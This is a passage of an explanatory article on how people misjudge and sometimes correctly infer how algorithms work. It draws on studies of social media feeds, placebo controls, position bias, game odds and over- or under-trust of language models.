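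Sky TG24's *Feed social* (30 August 2026), an Italian article that appears to discuss the same poll, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. The reverse is also possible, since people who enjoy a ranked feed have more reason to spend time on it. Age may also explain much of frequent users' preference for algorithmic feeds, if the heaviest users are mostly young. Sky TG24 says that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. In another YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, with support up from 38% in March 2023, while older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57% to 16%.

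Many people polled about feeds are comparing one they use every day with one they have to imagine. Their answers may not predict what they would do. Most participants in the *Nature* experiment on X were using the ranked feed when they joined the study, although they could have switched.

### Tough enemies that seem clever

Players attribute qualities to computer opponents much as Facebook's users attributed motives to their friends. Bungie, the studio behind the science-fiction shooting game *Halo*, saw this in play tests that two of its developers, Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer, described in a 2002 conference talk, *The Illusion of Intelligence*. When the enemies were weak, 8% of testers called them very intelligent. When the developers let the enemies survive more hits and do more damage, but left their decision-making unchanged, the share rose to 43%.

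Part of this rise may be reasonable. An enemy that dies in two seconds has no time to take cover, retreat or call for help, so a player who fights tougher enemies sees more of what the program can do. But toughness itself also seems to affect the ratings. A player who keeps losing finds a clever opponent a more natural explanation than a high health setting. Designers can use these ratings to judge whether a fight is satisfying, which is what Bungie wanted to know, but they are a poor measure of how well the program chooses its actions.

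Expectations can have a similar effect even when there is no program to judge. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which players felt more immersed when told that an AI was adapting a game's difficulty to them, although no such AI existed. In another experiment, people enjoyed an online game more when the screen showed a faster connection, whatever the real speed was.

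Power-ups that did nothing also made players feel more immersed. Hsu and colleagues point out that players may have felt more powerful because they expected to be, or may simply have enjoyed collecting shiny objects.

### Controls that do nothing

People who press a button to see fewer videos of one kind find it hard to judge the button's effect because they never see the feed they would have had otherwise. Mozilla therefore needed thousands of volunteers and a control group to measure what YouTube's buttons did.

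*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, examined how people react to a control that does not do what its label suggests. Participants looked at a Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of posts. The slider worked for some of them and picked posts at random for others. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. With the random slider, satisfaction was about one point higher on a seven-point scale than with no slider. When the posts did not match the setting, people often blamed themselves.

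Researchers call a fake control like this a placebo. The widely cited result is rather alarming because it suggests that a company could please its users with fake settings. Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the idea again with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a random one, a different button or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between the working slider and a shuffled feed with no control.

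The experiment also tested why a placebo might work:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People enjoy clicking on things | A button that only swapped the first two threads | No clear gain in satisfaction |
| People like having a control, used or not | A slider they left alone | No clear gain in satisfaction |
| Random posts are more interesting | A shuffled feed with no control | No clear gain in satisfaction |
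| People expect the control to improve the feed | Using either slider | Slightly more satisfied, through feeling in control |

The estimated chance that a person felt in control was 12% for those who used the random slider and 8% for those who did not. This is weak support for the last explanation, partly because people chose whether to use the slider, and only 28% of those who had the random one did. The people who used it may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

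The earlier study may have found a larger effect because it showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new ones, so even a random slider was useful. In the later study, people could scroll for the whole minute. A further test with 123 Twitter users looking at their own feeds also found little difference. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports similar results outside social media. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually made that more likely.

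The evidence that fake settings make people much happier is poor, but there is better evidence that people can't tell a fake setting from a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that participants explained away posts unrelated to the setting they had chosen.

### What people say about their own clicks

People can also be wrong about how a feed affects their behaviour. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested this with 585 people and screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and people had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read. They did this for three sets of posts.

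The researchers rotated the order, so that a post at the top for one person was fifth or ninth for another. They also hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Apart from chance, any difference in how often people chose the same post in different positions must then come from the position itself.

Posts in the lower half of the page had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same posts at the top. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean people chose them 40% less often. People chose the top post in 628 of 1,755 viewings (36%). They chose a post in the lower half 23% of the time on average, about a third less often.

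Afterwards, the researchers asked people how they had decided. Nearly all of them, 550, named the content of the posts. Only 27 mentioned position.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that people are unaware of. A simpler explanation is that participants read from the top and stopped once they had found three posts they liked. Someone who did that could truthfully say they had chosen by content, because they chose the best of what they had read. Position determined which posts they considered, but few people would think of that as a reason. Their answers would then be accurate but incomplete, like the attention maps that correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle in Pong without showing how the agent used it.

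The data did not support other common worries about ranking. A higher position did not make people rate a post as more relevant, better made or less misleading, and showing votes and comments had no clear effect on choices or ratings. The effect on choices is uncertain, with a plausible range from 23% lower odds to 63% higher. All fifty posts were already popular, so a large vote count did little to distinguish one from another. The experiment used still images and people knew they were in a study, but it suggests that ranking can redirect attention without changing people's opinions of what they read.

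### Odds that feel fair

Strategy games often display the chance that an attack will succeed, and players often don't believe it. Sid Meier, the designer of the *Civilization* games, described the problem in a 2010 talk to game developers. Test players who attacked with odds of three to one in their favour felt cheated when they lost, though at those odds they should lose about one battle in four. They did not complain when they won at one to three. Meier's team changed the game to bring results closer to players' expectations, and took recent losses into account to make repeated bad luck less likely.

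Many games in the *Fire Emblem* series do something similar with arithmetic. The program draws two random numbers between 0 and 100 and lets the attack hit if their average is below the displayed chance. An average of two numbers is usually near the middle, so high chances become higher and low ones lower. If p is the displayed chance, the real one is approximately:

real chance = 1 − 2(1 − p)², if p is at least ½

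real chance = 2p², if p is less than ½

A displayed hit chance of 90% is really 98%, and a displayed 30% is really 18%. At a true 90%, a player who makes ten attacks has a 65% chance of missing at least once. At 98%, that chance falls to 18%, which is closer to what players seem to expect from "90%".

Players misjudge the odds a game displays partly because they don't keep a tally. A miss at 90% is more memorable than nine hits, so it looks like evidence that the program is faulty or dishonest. Raising the real odds above the displayed ones removes the complaint but doesn't correct the misunderstanding. After a hundred hours with these generous odds, a player may well conclude that the next game, which displays accurate odds, is rigged.

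### The feeling that a feed knows its user

TikTok users often think the software is uncannily good. In interviews for *The Algorithmic Crystal* (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022), users described the feed as a reflection of themselves that showed several sides of their personality and changed as they did.

They had some grounds for this, because the ranking depends on what a person has watched. But users never see the thousands of videos the ranking left out, some of which might have suited them better. They also dismiss a poor choice with one swipe, but watch a good one for a minute and may talk about it the next day.

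Coincidence also explains some of the suspicion that phones listen to their owners. The Harvard Gazette article mentions this common question, and the computer scientist Sitan Chen comments that users can't tell which of their actions led to a recommendation. If a person watches 200 short videos a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching something they talked about that day, the chance of at least one match is about 18% a day and 75% over a week, even if the phone never listens. The person will remember the match and has no reason to count the videos that didn't match.

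People can be impressed even by an output that contains no information about them. Hsu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate, even though it moved at random. TikTok's ranking is far better than random, so the comparison shows only that a feeling of accuracy is weak evidence of actual accuracy. A user could get better evidence by looking through the feed of a friend of the same age and seeing how many of the videos seem just as apt.

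### Expecting one success to lead to another

Human abilities tend to go together, so a person's success at one task is often a good guide to what else they can do, but this is much less true of programs.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed participants a question that a person or a language model had got right or wrong, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. From nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in consistent and predictable ways, but that these generalisations predict other people's performance much better than that of language models.

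The researchers also found that a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it, especially when mistakes are costly. The reason is easier to see with a rule for when to rely on a program. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. A person who thinks the program will be right with probability q should use it if:

q > c / (1 + c)

If c is 9, so that a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the person should use the program only when they are more than 90% sure of it. A strong model might give such impressive answers that its user is 95% sure of it on every task, even though it is right only 80% of the time. Each use then loses 1 on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9). A weaker model makes obvious mistakes, so the same user trusts it only with a few easy tasks, where it is right 97% of the time. Each of those uses gains 0.7 on average. The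 strong model does more harm, despite being better at almost everything, because its user doesn't know where it fails.

People can also trust a program too little. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge a program's mistakes by how hard the task would be for a person. If it fails at something a child could do, they conclude that it must also be bad at harder things. The researchers found this pattern in laboratory experiments and in a field experiment with a program that gave parenting advice. Potential users lost trust in the program when its wrong answers were unlike those a person might give, even though such answers were no worse a sign of how well it would do elsewhere.

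People have made both errors about game-playing agents. A spectator who hears that KataGo beats professionals will probably assume that it can detect when a large group of stones is about to die. Someone who saw Claude get lost in Pokémon could easily have assumed, wrongly, that language models would never finish the game.

### When folk theories are right

Many of users' theories about their feeds are correct. Fifteen of the 40 people in Eslami and colleagues' study already knew that Facebook filtered their feeds. Three had learned it from other people or the news, and twelve had worked it out by comparison, for instance by noticing that they had 900 friends but saw posts from about 30. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached.

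Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I 'like' it, then I hide it*, found ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users. One belief from the earlier interviews was that responding to a friend brings more of that friend's posts. This is broadly right, because the ranking learns from past responses. After the 2015 study, 21 of the 30 people who answered the follow-up had begun to steer their feeds by liking more selectively, visiting friends' pages or switching to the most recent posts. Bucher (2016) argues that such reactions matter beyond the individual, because people's feelings about an algorithm affect their behaviour, which in turn helps to shape the algorithm.

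Users have sometimes found faults that the company had missed. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a black face at one end and a white face at the other, then swapping the two. Twitter replied that its earlier checks had found no bias, but it looked again. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* reports that the company found its software more likely to crop out black people than white people, and masculine-looking people than feminine-looking people. Twitter then planned to stop using the automatic crop.

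Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, and some believed that the app held back videos by people from marginalised groups. In December 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik had published leaked rules showing that moderators did limit the reach of some videos by disabled people, among others. TikTok said this had been a temporary and mistaken attempt to prevent bullying. The users were right that such a practice had existed, although some of them may have read about it in the press. The leaked rules also concerned decisions by moderators, not a preference that the ranking system had learned.

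Public complaints are a useful source of leads. Burrell et al. (2019) collected tweets that mentioned "Twitter's algorithm" to find out what worried people and what they did about it. However, the famous cases in which users were right are a selected sample, because wrong theories seldom make the news. Eslami and colleagues mention Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, when the pictures were actually common in feeds because other people liked them. Many *League of Legends* players believe in a "loser's queue", in which matchmaking deliberately puts them on teams likely to lose, but the theory did badly when someone tested it.

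Theories about a system's inputs and outputs are probably more reliable than theories about motives, because users can try things and watch the result. Anyone could check Twitter's cropping in a minute by swapping two faces. A Facebook user who thought a friend was avoiding her could have visited the friend's page and found the missing posts, but she first had to suspect that the feed was leaving them out.
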